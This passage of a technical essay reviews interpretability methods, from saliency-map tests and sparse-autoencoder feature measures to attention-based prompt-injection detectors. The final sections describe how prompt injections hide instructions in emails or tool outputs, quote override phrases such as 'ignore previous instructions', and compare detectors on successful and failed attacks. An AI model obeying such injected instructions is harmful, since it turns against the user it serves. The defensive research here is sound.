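Draelos and Carin compared the two methods on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs of 20 kinds of object. They removed the averaging step from a ResNet and a DenseNet, because the two methods would otherwise have produced the same maps. Then they measured the distance between each map and the locations the model had used. HiResCAM's distance was 0 for every class, and Grad-CAM's ranged from 0.63 to 3.03. HiResCAM's distance had to be 0 because, in these networks, the locations used are by definition the ones it computes. Grad-CAM's distances still show how far its maps stray from those locations.

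They also showed people 250 pairs of maps and collected 3,750 judgements. In 18 of the 20 classes, people more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be more focused on the object. The Grad-CAM maps also overlapped slightly more with hand-drawn outlines of the objects, at 31.8% against 29.1% in the ResNet and 29.4% against 28.9% in the DenseNet.

Draelos and Carin argue that a map's overlap with an object's outline doesn't show whether it explains the model correctly. If a model recognises trains by the tracks, a correct map should highlight the tracks, so it will score badly against an outline of the train. Grad-CAM maps tend to be larger and smoother, which helps them cover the object whether or not the model used all of it. In two examples from chest scans, Grad-CAM made it seem that a model had detected lung abnormalities from the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

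### A network that can't use the bottom of the image

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a network that cannot use part of the image, so part of the correct saliency map is known in advance. They took a version of VGG16, an image classifier, and permanently set to zero all connections from the lower 9 of the 14 rows in its last convolutional layer. The remaining rows still draw on neighbouring parts of the image, so only the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows (24%) had no effect on the output. After training, the network's top five guesses included the correct class for 87.0% of images, compared with 90.4% for the same network with those connections intact.

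They then made 100 composite images, each with one animal in the unusable strip and another of the same species above it, and used an image model to generate another 100 that look more natural. The table gives the length of the vector of map values in the strip as a percentage of the length for the whole map. A uniform map would score about 49.

| Method | Composite images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
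| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

All the correct values are zero. Ablation-CAM's failure is the most instructive because the method doesn't use gradients. It zeroes each channel and measures the drop in the score, which does test the channel's influence. But it then multiplies the channel's whole grid by that one number, which assigns influence to locations that had none.

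HiResCAM avoids the error because the gradients in the blocked rows are zero, but it makes a different one. Its map marks positions in the last convolutional layer, and each position draws on a wider area of the image than it covers on the stretched map. The map was blank over the lower 61% of the image, so a band covering 37% of the image could affect the prediction without ever showing up on it.

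Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved that in a simple untrained network with more than 20 channels, Grad-CAM's expected score is positive wherever the image isn't blank, including the half the network can't use. This is partly because the method's last step replaces negative totals with zero. With random weights, the totals are as likely to be negative as positive, so removing the negative ones leaves a positive average.

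### Scrambling the network

A better-known test, from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), replaces a trained network's parameters with random numbers, starting from the output layer and working down, and checks whether the map changes. If the map stays the same, it can't be showing what the network learned.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM maps changed, but Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM maps barely did. Guided Backprop computes gradients but discards negative values on the way back through each ReLU, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Guided Backprop and Grad-CAM maps together. Adebayo and colleagues compared such maps to the output of an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without using a model.

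In maps made with gradient times input and integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had scrambled many layers. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high when they ignored signs, but with signs included it fell to zero almost as soon as they scrambled the top layers. Both methods multiply a gradient by the input, and the input was still a picture of a bird. A reader of these maps can therefore make the opposite mistake from a reader of plain gradients, and see mostly the input and little of the weight applied to it.

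In a second check, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. These networks memorised their training data but did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, which looked like a sensible explanation even though the network had not learned to recognise digits.

The masked network shows the limits of these checks. Grad-CAM passed them, yet it highlights a strip that has no effect on the output. Guided Backprop failed them, yet it would assign exactly zero to that strip, because no path leads from there to the output. So a map can pass the checks while depending on the network's parameters in the wrong way, and a map that fails because it barely depends on them can still be blank where it should be.

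### Criticism of the checks

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images had influenced the results. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so any method's maps may highlight it for both a trained network and a random one. They designed tasks where the two maps should differ. In one, each image paired two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Both the plain gradient and Guided Backprop highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both photographs for a random one. They relied on example maps, but these are enough to refute the claim that Guided Backprop never depends on the model.

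*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) likewise found that the results varied with the model, the task and the randomisation method.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected to using the checks to rank methods. The usual score rewards low similarity between the maps before and after scrambling. Pure noise scores extremely well because two random maps have nothing in common. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which may partly explain why they did well.

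Scrambling the upper layers also leaves the activations below them unchanged, and large activations are likely to contribute more than small ones whatever random weights multiply them. Suppose one group of activations is at least ten times as large as another group with the same number of members. Binder and colleagues' formula implies that when the larger group's contribution under random weights is positive, the smaller group's contribution exceeds it at most about 3% of the time. A correct map should therefore keep some of its structure after scrambling. In a ResNet, whose layers add to a running signal much as a transformer's do, scrambling one late layer hardly changed the class scores, so a correct map should hardly change either.

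When Binder and colleagues instead replaced the highlighted patches of 1,000 images with blurred copies, the ranking reversed. Guided Backprop identified the patches that mattered to the prediction better than the plain gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients. Blurring has its own problems, but it at least tests the trained network. Binder and colleagues recommend using randomisation only as a yes-or-no test of whether the map responds to the parameters, which seems right.

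### Evaluation in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the randomisation check for this modest purpose. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to maps from an image transformer, scrambling layers from the deepest upward. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) scrambles layers from the top down, from the bottom up and one at a time. Starting at the bottom addresses part of Binder and colleagues' objection, because it destroys the large activations that would otherwise persist.

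Even the tests used to score explanations of language models have been unreliable. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) examines a test that keeps each word with a probability equal to its saliency value, then measures how well the model's output is preserved. Methods that assign higher saliency values overall keep more words, which makes the test easier. On film reviews, random saliency values kept about 80 words and scored 0.132 on the test, while the gradient methods kept about 20 and scored less than 0.09.

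Huang and Chan corrected this by raising each method's scores to a power chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share of words. They tested a chat model from Meta's Llama family and one from Mistral on five datasets. The table gives averages for the two models, and higher is better.

| Scores | Output preserved by keeping the top words | Output changed by removing them |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.427 and 0.365 | 0.779 and 0.499 |
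| Plain gradient | 0.500 and 0.467 | 0.878 and 0.490 |
| Gradient × input | 0.504 and 0.467 | 0.878 and 0.493 |
| Huang and Chan's method | 0.487 and 0.454 | 0.919 and 0.520 |

Multiplying by the input made almost no difference here, possibly because word vectors vary less in length than pixels do in brightness. The test also requires scores between 0 and 1, so a method gets no credit for identifying words that count against the output.

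Huang and Chan's own method combines the gradient with each word's value vector and a loosened form of its attention weight, so it approximates the word's contribution in the direction that matters to the answer. It came first in the test that removed words, but no method was clearly best in the test that kept them. Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than half of the words. The models may need that much context, or the methods may put the top words in the wrong order, and the results don't show which.

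These tests have no correct map to compare with. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) derived reference maps from physics in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*. They trained a small network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a simplified three-variable model of convection. A small disturbance soon shrinks to a minor deviation in some states of this system and changes the whole trajectory in others, so sensitivity to small changes is worth knowing for its own sake. They used the system's equations to compute separate references for plain gradients, for methods with a built-in baseline such as gradient times input, and for methods with a chosen baseline such as integrated gradients. The references differed, which confirms that these methods don't approximate a single true explanation.

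The network's forecasts were almost perfect, with an R² of 0.9999, but its gradients and attributions could depart most from the references in the states it forecast best. The plain gradient is the network's exact slope, so the mismatch there comes from the network, which had learned nearly the right outputs without the right slopes. A forecaster who used its saliency map to infer the physics would be wrong, even though the map describes the network correctly.

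## Can learned features and the weights between them be read by size?

The weighted sums discussed so far are part of the networks themselves. Interpretability researchers also fit sums of their own, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things and is hard to label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of directions, called features or latents, and uses a few of them at a time to rebuild an activation vector x from inside the network:

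x ≈ b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Here fᵢ is the activation of feature i, dᵢ is its decoder direction and b is a constant vector. On any one token, most of the activations are zero. Researchers usually label a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active. But the most active features did not necessarily do the most to produce the output, because fᵢ is only the weight on dᵢ and does not by itself measure influence.

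### Activations have no fixed scale

Halving a feature's activation fᵢ and doubling its decoder direction dᵢ leaves the sum unchanged. An activation of 4 with a decoder direction of length 1 adds the same vector as an activation of 2 with the same direction at length 2. Comparing the activations of two features therefore makes sense only if their decoder directions are equally long.

SAE training penalises activity, which keeps most features at zero. If the penalty counted only the activation fᵢ, training could lower it by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder directions dᵢ. Anthropic's early SAEs prevented this by fixing every direction at length 1. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a later version that lets the lengths vary and penalises fᵢ‖dᵢ‖, the activation times the length of dᵢ (the decoder norm). That product is the usual corrected measure of a feature's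 activity.

To convert an existing SAE, Anthropic's researchers multiply each feature's encoder parameters by ‖dᵢ‖ and divide dᵢ by the same number. The encoder ends in a ReLU, and scaling a ReLU's input by a positive number scales its output by the same factor, so the new activation is exactly fᵢ‖dᵢ‖ and the rebuilt vector stays the same.

Like Kobayashi and colleagues' measure for attention, the product gives the size of what a feature adds, but not how the rest of the network uses it.

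### What the corrected activation leaves out

In *Beyond Input Activations*, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's most active features are the ones its answers depend on. They zeroed some features in one layer of a nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and checked whether it still gave exactly the right answers to reading-comprehension questions it had previously answered correctly. They ranked the features either by average activation over the prompt or by activation times the gradient of the answer's score.

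| Features zeroed | Still correct, ranked by activation | Still correct, ranked by activation × gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 94.8% | 80.5% |
| Top 10 | 91.8% | 51.2% |
| Top 30 | 75.4% | 37.8% |
| Bottom 10 | 98.5% | 98.1% |

A feature's activation gives some indication of its importance, since zeroing the ten most active features does more damage than zeroing the ten least active. But most of the features that the answer depended on were not among the most active.

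A feature can even make a large change to the activation vector and hardly affect the answer. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, gave another nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model the text "In Turkey, people commonly speak", and it assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. They had ranked the features for this type of question with a statistical score for how closely each one's activation goes along with the answer's probability. Zeroing the top-ranked feature changed the activation vectors four times as much as zeroing the 23rd, with decoder norms included. Yet the first removal barely moved the probability, and the second raised it to 0.403. (They picked this example after the main analysis because it showed such a contrast, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens.)

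The statistical score has a problem that more text can't fix. Suppose two coordinates of the activation vector are always equal in natural text, and the output equals the second. Plotting the output against the first coordinate gives a perfect line with slope 1, but changing the first coordinate alone does nothing. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that if an intervention moves the activations in a direction that never varies in the data, observations alone can't determine the size or even the sign of its effect.

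Guo and colleagues compared two ways of predicting the effect of zeroing a feature, using four language models and eleven types of task. One was a straight-line fit of the answer's log-probability to the feature's activation at the final token. The other multiplied the planned change by the gradient. Among removals that had any effect, the gradient predicted the right sign in 91 to 97% of cases and the straight line in 17 to 35%. The straight line looks worse than guessing partly because a prediction of zero was counted as wrong, and the line predicts zero for any feature that is active only at earlier tokens.

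The gradient's predictions failed for very large changes, though. When a feature's direction was added to the activations at strengths up to the highest seen in the data, the gradient gave the right sign of the effect for nearly all features. At five times that highest strength, the actual effect per unit of change differed from the prediction by more than half for most features.

### Features that seem new in a chat model

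In comparisons between two models, researchers have made the reverse mistake and relied on the decoder norm alone.

Developers turn a base model, which simply continues text, into a chat model by training it further. To find out what that training changed, researchers use a crosscoder, a dictionary fitted to both models at once. Each feature has one activation fⱼ, shared by the two models, and two decoder directions, one for rebuilding the base model's activations and one for rebuilding the chat model's. If chat training introduced a new concept, its base direction has nothing to rebuild and should shrink to zero. Jack Lindsey and colleagues, who introduced crosscoders in 2024, therefore sorted features by their relative norm:

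Δ = ½ · (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))

A feature found only in the base model scores 0, one equally strong in both models scores 0.5, and one found only in the chat model scores 1. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) label a feature "chat-only" if it scores at least 0.9, so its base norm is at most a fifth of its chat norm.

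A new concept should have a base norm near zero, but a concept that both models have can have one too. Minder and colleagues found two ways training can cause this.

They call the first one "complete shrinkage". The original crosscoders are trained with an L1 penalty, which adds fⱼ(‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖) to the loss for each feature. Suppose a concept has size 3 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, and training minimises the squared error plus the size of the rebuilt concept. The total is smallest when the concept is rebuilt at size 2.5 for the chat model and 0 for the base model, where any larger size would add more to the penalty than it removes from the squared error. The concept then scores 1 and looks new, although the base model has it too.

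In the other artifact, latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits a shared concept into a chat-only feature and a base-only feature. If a concept has activation 5 and a decoder norm of 1 in each model, the sparsity penalty for a single shared feature is 5 × (1 + 1) = 10. Two separate features have the same total penalty, 5 × 1 + 5 × 1 = 10, and reconstruct both models' activations equally well, so training doesn't favor the shared version. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only features with nearly identical directions. But about 60% of these pairs were mainly active on different texts, so in some cases the two models may really use the same concept in different contexts.

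Latent scaling checks a suspicious feature by measuring how well its chat direction explains the base model's activations. It finds the multiplier β that brings βfⱼd_chat closest to those activations, does the same for the chat model's activations, and divides the first multiplier by the second. Suppose a feature is active on 100 texts, and the chat model represents the concept on all of them but the base model on only 80, at the same strength. The ratio is then 0.8, whereas a feature that is truly specific to the chat model should have a ratio near 0. Applying the check separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base activations and to the part left over shows which artifact is responsible, because decoupling leaves the concept in the reconstruction and shrinkage leaves it in the remainder.

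Minder and colleagues also trained crosscoders with BatchTopK, which has no penalty on norms. It keeps only the strongest activations in each batch of texts and sets the others to zero. A concept split across two features takes two of the limited places instead of one, so training favours a single shared feature. The table shows how many features looked exclusive to the further-trained model, and how many of those were not exclusive according to latent scaling (a ratio above 0.6).

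| Further-trained model | L1: apparently new | L1: false | BatchTopK: apparently new | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

A threshold of 0.6 is also lenient. Only 13 of the 3,176 L1 features for Gemma's chat model had ratios below 0.2, compared with 301 of the same number of BatchTopK features taken from the top of the norm ranking. Those 301 are more than twice the 134 that pass the norm threshold. With BatchTopK, then, the norm produces few false alarms but misses many features that are specific to the chat model. In the last two rows the norm found no such features, so those rows don't test whether its labels are right.

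The labels also need to be tested against behaviour. Minder and colleagues added the chat directions of selected features to the base model's activations, ran these through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's own. With BatchTopK, adding the half of the features with the highest relative norm reduced this distance by 50% near the start of a reply, while adding the other half reduced it by 6%. With L1, the top half did no better than the bottom half.

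This comparison somewhat favours BatchTopK. The L1 features in it all had relative norms between 0.9 and 1, which leaves little room to distinguish them by norm, whereas the BatchTopK features covered a wider range. But ranking the same L1 features by latent scaling did pick out the ones that mattered, so they differed in ways the norm didn't capture. All these results come from middle layers of fairly small models.

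### Reading the connections between features

Features can also serve to describe how one part of a network affects another. A transcoder is a dictionary that reads the input of a feed-forward layer and predicts the layer's output. According to *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), an earlier feature i contributes

fᵢ · (dᵢ·eⱼ)

to a later feature j, where eⱼ is the encoder direction along which the later feature reads its input. The part in brackets is the same for every text. Researchers call it a virtual weight, because no single parameter of the network stores it. If virtual weights could be read by size, one could work out what a model does without running it on any text, much as a programmer reads source code. But the contribution also depends on fᵢ, and a large virtual weight can join two features that are never active together.

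Such connections are hard to avoid. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. Thousands of directions can't all be at right angles to one another in 256 dimensions, so even unrelated tokens and features have nonzero dot products. The full set of connections between the model's tokens, positions, features and outputs comes to 331 million virtual weights, but the model has only 2.9 million parameters, so training can't adjust each connection separately. Turner and colleagues count a virtual weight as interference if it is irrelevant to the model's behaviour or makes that behaviour worse.

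They score each virtual weight in two ways. Its effectiveness is how much the output probabilities would change without it, for better or worse. For a weight w that leads directly to output token j, they estimate this as

½ · w² · E[s² · pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)]

where s is the activation of the source, pⱼ is the probability the model gives to token j, and E is the average over a large body of text. The last factor makes an enormous difference. If p is 0.3, then p(1 − p) is 0.21, and if p is 0.0001, it is about 0.0001. Two equally large weights from the same source can therefore differ in effectiveness by a factor of about 2,000.

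The other score, helpfulness, is the average rise in the model's loss when the weight is removed. Removing a harmful weight improves the predictions, so its helpfulness is negative.

The main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, which the model completes by predicting "E" after the token "IN". The score for each possible next token is the sum of its scores from three paths. The top-scoring token is "Mrs" on the direct path from the current token and its position, "ely" on the attention path and "ATION" on the feed-forward path. "E" has the highest total because all three paths give it a fairly high score.

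The largest virtual weight from "IN" to any output points to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN", because other paths keep the probability of "utions" low. Its small effect is harmful, since raising the probability of a token that is never correct lowers the probability of the correct one. Sorting the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size puts "T" first and "E" second, which both make sense after "IN" in capitalised text.

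Large weights aren't always misleading. In the same model, a feature for Chinese text has its largest weights on the Chinese full stop and on the bytes that begin Chinese characters. These weights are among the helpful ones, and sorting by effectiveness instead of size hardly changes the list. But a feature for the ends of French and other European words has its largest weights on Arabic-script tokens, and those weights are ineffective or harmful. Size alone doesn't show whether a feature's largest weights are helpful.

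Effectiveness doesn't completely separate helpful weights from harmful ones either. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective were all helpful, but those in the middle range were a mix of helpful and harmful.

### How many connections can be removed?

Turner and colleagues then removed virtual weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective. Removing 70% of them raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct token by about 1%. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07 nats, which they round up to 0.1. Removing the smallest weights first raised the loss far more, whatever percentage they removed. When they looked at each kind of connection separately, the only exception was the negative weights from features to outputs.

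The remaining 15% is still about 50 million weights, for a model with a single layer. A better score would probably not shorten the list much, because nearly half the virtual weights in a random sample had positive average helpfulness. But most of these help very little. Turner and colleagues estimate that the most helpful 2.4% of weights provide 90% of the total helpfulness, though this adds up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and removing many at once may have different effects. They suspect that a clearer description would need different features rather than a better filter for these connections.

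The model's loss was still falling when training stopped, so further training might have removed some of the harmful connections. A more important limitation for safety work is that both scores are averages over ordinary text, so a connection that matters only for a rare kind of prompt would look ineffective. An auditor may be looking for just such a connection.

### Effects that cancel over a dataset

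A virtual weight often helps on some tokens and hurts on others. These effects cancel in the average, so Turner and colleagues needed about a billion tokens to estimate helpfulness. Effectiveness doesn't have this problem, because it squares each effect before averaging.

Other methods run into the same cancellation when they sum attributions, which are estimates of how much each component contributed to an output, over many texts. Suppose a component raises the correct answer's score by 2 on 60 prompts and lowers it by 2 on 40. Its average effect is +0.4, although it moves every answer by 2. *AtP* (2024), which estimates the effects of activation patching from gradients, measures this with a cancellation ratio:

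1 − |Σ effects| / Σ |effects|

In the example, this ratio is 1 − 40/200 = 0.8. A ratio of 0 means all the effects have the same sign, and 1 means they cancel completely. The paper reports that cancellation is frequent and, together with imprecise estimates, could cause a search to miss important components. The paper therefore averages the sizes of the effects and ignores their signs.

Averaging absolute values detects the component in the example and correctly gives its typical effect as 2. It doesn't show whether the component helps or hurts, so it is best to report the signed average as well. It is also more sensitive to noise. Random errors in a signed average tend to cancel as the dataset grows, but taking absolute values makes every error positive, so a component with no effect still gets a score above zero.

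Absolute values are right for combining measurements from different texts, because the model never adds its response to one text to its response to another. Within a single prediction, the model does add the contributions, and those with opposite signs cancel, so the metric has to keep the signs.

Turner and colleagues found a case of this in a feature that is active on line breaks in computer code. Its largest positive incoming weights come from positions in the text, which suggests that it depends on how far into the text a token is. But position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two inputs offset each other almost exactly, so their sum is nearly constant. Adding up the absolute values of the two inputs would have made position look like the feature's main input.

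Using absolute values instead of signed contributions can change the apparent size of an explanation by a factor of hundreds. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, counted how many of the 46,080 components of a small GPT-2-style model are needed to account for 90% of a predicted token's score. The median was 53 with signed contributions and 23,971 with absolute values. Such a gap can arise when many small contributions cancel. Suppose two components contribute +6 and +4, and another 2,000 contribute +0.1 or −0.1 in equal numbers. The signed total is 10, and the first two components supply all of it. But the absolute values add up to 210, and reaching 90% of that takes 1,792 components.

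Removal tests support keeping the signs of the contributions. When Oskin removed the 16 components with the largest positive contributions, the predicted token's score fell by 5.1 times the average change in the other tokens' scores. For the 16 with the largest absolute contributions, the ratio was 2.9, partly because some of them had been lowering the predicted token's score. Even the signed contributions overstated the effect of removal. The score fell by only about half the sum of the removed contributions, because the remaining components changed their outputs and compensated for the rest.

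## Can attention-based alarms work without measuring influence?

An alarm for attacks on a language model can work without measuring influence, because it only needs a number that is usually higher, or usually lower, during an attack. Explaining the model's output requires a number that reflects what produced it. For example, if a layer's activations predict that a chatbot will refuse a request, they could be used to detect refusals even if the layer played no part in causing them. AUROC, the usual score for detectors, measures only how well they separate one kind of case from another, so attention can get a high AUROC and still be a poor guide to influence.

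### How Attention Tracker works

Language models often read emails, web pages and other text that an attacker may have written. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides an instruction in that text, such as "ignore previous instructions", hoping the model will obey it instead of the user.

Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, examined attention from the last token of the prompt, where the model begins its answer. On normal inputs, some heads put much of their attention on the user's instruction. On inputs with an injection, the same heads moved attention to the injected text. The detector measures this shift. If A(I) is a head's total attention on the instruction and A(D) its total attention on the data, the head's focus score is

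A(I) / (A(I) + A(D))

The paper gives A(I) alone, but the demonstration code on Hugging Face divides it by the sum. The detector averages the focus score over a few selected heads and flags the input if the average falls below a threshold, which is 0.5 by default in the Hugging Face code.

To select the heads, Hung and colleagues asked GPT-4 for 30 random sentences and made an attacked copy of each by adding "Ignore previous instruction and say ...". They keep a head if

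μ_normal − kσ_normal > μ_attack + kσ_attack

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the head's score on each set, and k is 4. A head with means of 0.8 and 0.3 passes if both standard deviations are 0.05, because 0.6 is greater than 0.5. It fails if they are 0.07. In Llama-3-8B, only about 0.3% of heads pass, which is three of its 1,024. These gave an AUROC of 0.986 on one set of attacks, compared with 0.821 for all heads together. Across five models and two datasets, the AUROC was between 0.97 and 1.00.

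The rule selects heads whose attention differs between normal and attacked texts without testing whether those heads affect the answer, so a head could be selected even if removing it changed nothing. That is acceptable in a detector, but Hung and colleagues also write that attacks manipulate attention, "causing the model to prioritize the injected instruction". They support this causal claim with a correlation. The kinds of attack that succeed more often also draw more attention away from the original instruction.

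### What the missing value vectors change

The focus score can be far from the contributions. Suppose a head puts 0.06 of its attention on the instruction, 0.14 on the data and the rest on other tokens, such as the start of the text. The focus score is 0.06/0.20 = 0.30, so a threshold of 0.5 flags the input. If the instruction's value vectors have length 2 and the data's have length 0.5, the weighted lengths are 0.12 and 0.07, and the same ratio becomes 0.12/0.19 = 0.63. By this measure the head drew more on the instruction than on the data, but someone who read the alarm as an explanation would conclude the opposite.

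The detector may lose nothing, though. If the lengths are 2 and 0.5 in every text, including them turns a focus score of 0.5 into 0.8 and leaves all texts in the same order. A user who moved the threshold to 0.8 would flag exactly the same texts as before, including this one. For a single head, then, leaving out the lengths harms detection only if they vary from text to text. (With several heads, the average can also change the order if the lengths differ between heads.)

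### Successful and unsuccessful attacks

Two evaluations from October 2026 reached very different results. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) tested Attention Tracker and four other detectors on two current open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. They put 2,000 attacks per model into one template, with a trusted task followed by external content, and compared them with 1,000 harmless inputs in the same template. Another language model judged an attack successful if the response did what the injected text asked. 800 attacks succeeded on Qwen and 569 on Gemma.

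The table gives the AUROC of each detector against the harmless inputs.

| Detector | Qwen, successful | Qwen, unsuccessful | Gemma, successful | Gemma, unsuccessful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role Confusion | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| J-Lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

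The other four detectors use the model's activations instead of its attention. PIShield is a classifier trained to tell clean prompts from injected ones, and the exposure probe is trained to detect when an agent has just read an injection. J-Lens translates activations into words and looks for concepts such as "fake" or "injection". Role Confusion measures how closely the model's representation of the external text resembles that of a system message, which has more authority than external text.

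Attention Tracker was the best of the five detectors on successful attacks but poor on unsuccessful ones. On all attacks together, it scored 0.794 on Qwen, below the exposure probe's 0.836, and 0.707 on Gemma, well below PIShield's 0.935. Which detector is better therefore depends on whether the user wants to find every injection or only those the model is likely to follow.

Gupta and Tembey suggest that PIShield and J-Lens respond to the model's recognition of an attack, which may help it refuse, while Attention Tracker responds to something closer to the injected text's effect on the response. The results fit this account, but successful attacks may also differ from unsuccessful ones in wording, length or type, as they acknowledge. They introduced one such difference themselves by replacing some failed attacks with successful rewrites, which add a directive to treat the embedded instruction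 as authoritative. These rewrites make up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma but only 53 of the 800 on Qwen. Since the gap between successful and unsuccessful attacks is about the same size in both models (0.25 and 0.26), the added directive probably isn't the main reason for it.

Even a perfect correlation with success would not show that attention makes the model obey. Earlier layers might represent the injected text as a command, and that representation might both draw attention from the selected heads and lead the model to obey by some other route. Qwen certainly has other routes, because it uses ordinary attention in only every fourth layer. The other layers pass information between tokens in a different way, and Attention Tracker can't read them. The detector nevertheless did better on Qwen than on Gemma, where it reads every layer. Gupta and Tembey call for causal interventions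 as a next step.

### Near-chance results on AgentDojo

Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested Attention Tracker on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model uses tools to carry out tasks and the tools' output contains the injections. They used the same five model families as Hung and colleagues. The average AUROC was 0.57, with 0.39 for Qwen, 0.50 for Phi, 0.53 for Llama, 0.59 for Mistral and 0.83 for Gemma.

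There were only 51 samples, 25 from banking tasks and 26 from tasks in a workplace chat program. If half were attacks and all were used for testing, a detector that guessed at random would score between about 0.34 and 0.66 in 95% of such tests. The range would be wider if only some were used. Four of the five results fall within even the narrower range. The test therefore can't rule out a weak signal in those four models, but a detector as accurate as the original should have scored far higher.

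Kawasaki and Lee also tried selecting the heads on the same kind of data as the test data, and built a replacement called AttnDA. It uses the same focus scores but includes all heads and gives each its own multiplier. The multiplier can be positive or negative, and its magnitude is larger when the head's score differs more consistently between attacks and normal inputs. The table gives average AUROC over the five models.

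| Test data | Attention Tracker, heads from the 30 sentences | Attention Tracker, heads from similar data | AttnDA, trained on similar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepset (short prompts) | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| LLMail-Inject (emails) | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent (tool use) | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| AgentDojo (tool use) | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

AttnDA's 0.94 on AgentDojo is the most informative figure here. AttnDA also uses attention weights and no value vectors, so the weights did contain a usable signal, and the missing value vectors can't be the main reason that Attention Tracker failed. (The 95% interval for the 0.94 runs from 0.84 to 1.00, and it doesn't allow for the small training set.)

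A better explanation is that the signal moved to other heads and partly changed direction. In Qwen2-1.5B, the focus score rose under attack in 42% of heads on AgentDojo, whereas on short prompts and emails it fell in nearly all the heads that mattered. Attention Tracker keeps only heads whose score falls. The 42% figure is rough, because about a quarter of the heads didn't reliably keep the same sign when Kawasaki and Lee resampled the training data. AttnDA didn't transfer well either, scoring only 0.62 on AgentDojo when trained on the 30 sentences.

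Long inputs may also have lowered the scores of harmless texts. Suppose, as another invented example, that each data token gets a thousandth of the attention given to the whole instruction. The focus score is then 1/1.5 = 0.67 with 500 data tokens and 1/6 = 0.17 with 5,000, even without an attack. Hung and colleagues had reported that data length hardly mattered, but they tested this on one model with a fixed instruction. On AgentDojo, where the inputs were much longer than the short prompts, the focus scores of harmless and attacked inputs largely overlapped in Llama.

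### Reconciling the two evaluations

The definition of an attack may account for part of the disagreement. Kawasaki and Lee counted every injection as an attack, whether or not the model obeyed it. If most of the injections failed, their 0.57 should be compared with the 0.64 to 0.69 that Gupta and Tembey found for unsuccessful attacks, which removes most of the conflict.

The inputs differed too. Gupta and Tembey clearly labelled the task and the external content, and their harmless inputs had the same layout as the attacks. AgentDojo's tool outputs are long and structured. Kawasaki and Lee also used only older models, with at most nine billion parameters. Neither study varied these conditions one at a time. The studies also didn't measure the lengths of value vectors, so it is still unknown whether including them would make the alarm more reliable.

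### When attention moves and behaviour doesn't follow

A study of automatic graders shows that a shift in attention is not enough to explain why a defence works. *Important You should give me full credits!* (2026) tested instructions meant to stop a grading model from obeying commands inside the answers it marks. In Qwen3-4B, three such instructions drew attention away from the injected command, but some worked much better than others, and more attention to the defence did not reliably mean stronger suppression of the attack. The attention scores were averaged over all heads and layers, which may have hidden a few heads that did matter. Still, someone choosing a defence by its attention map could have picked one of the weaker ones.

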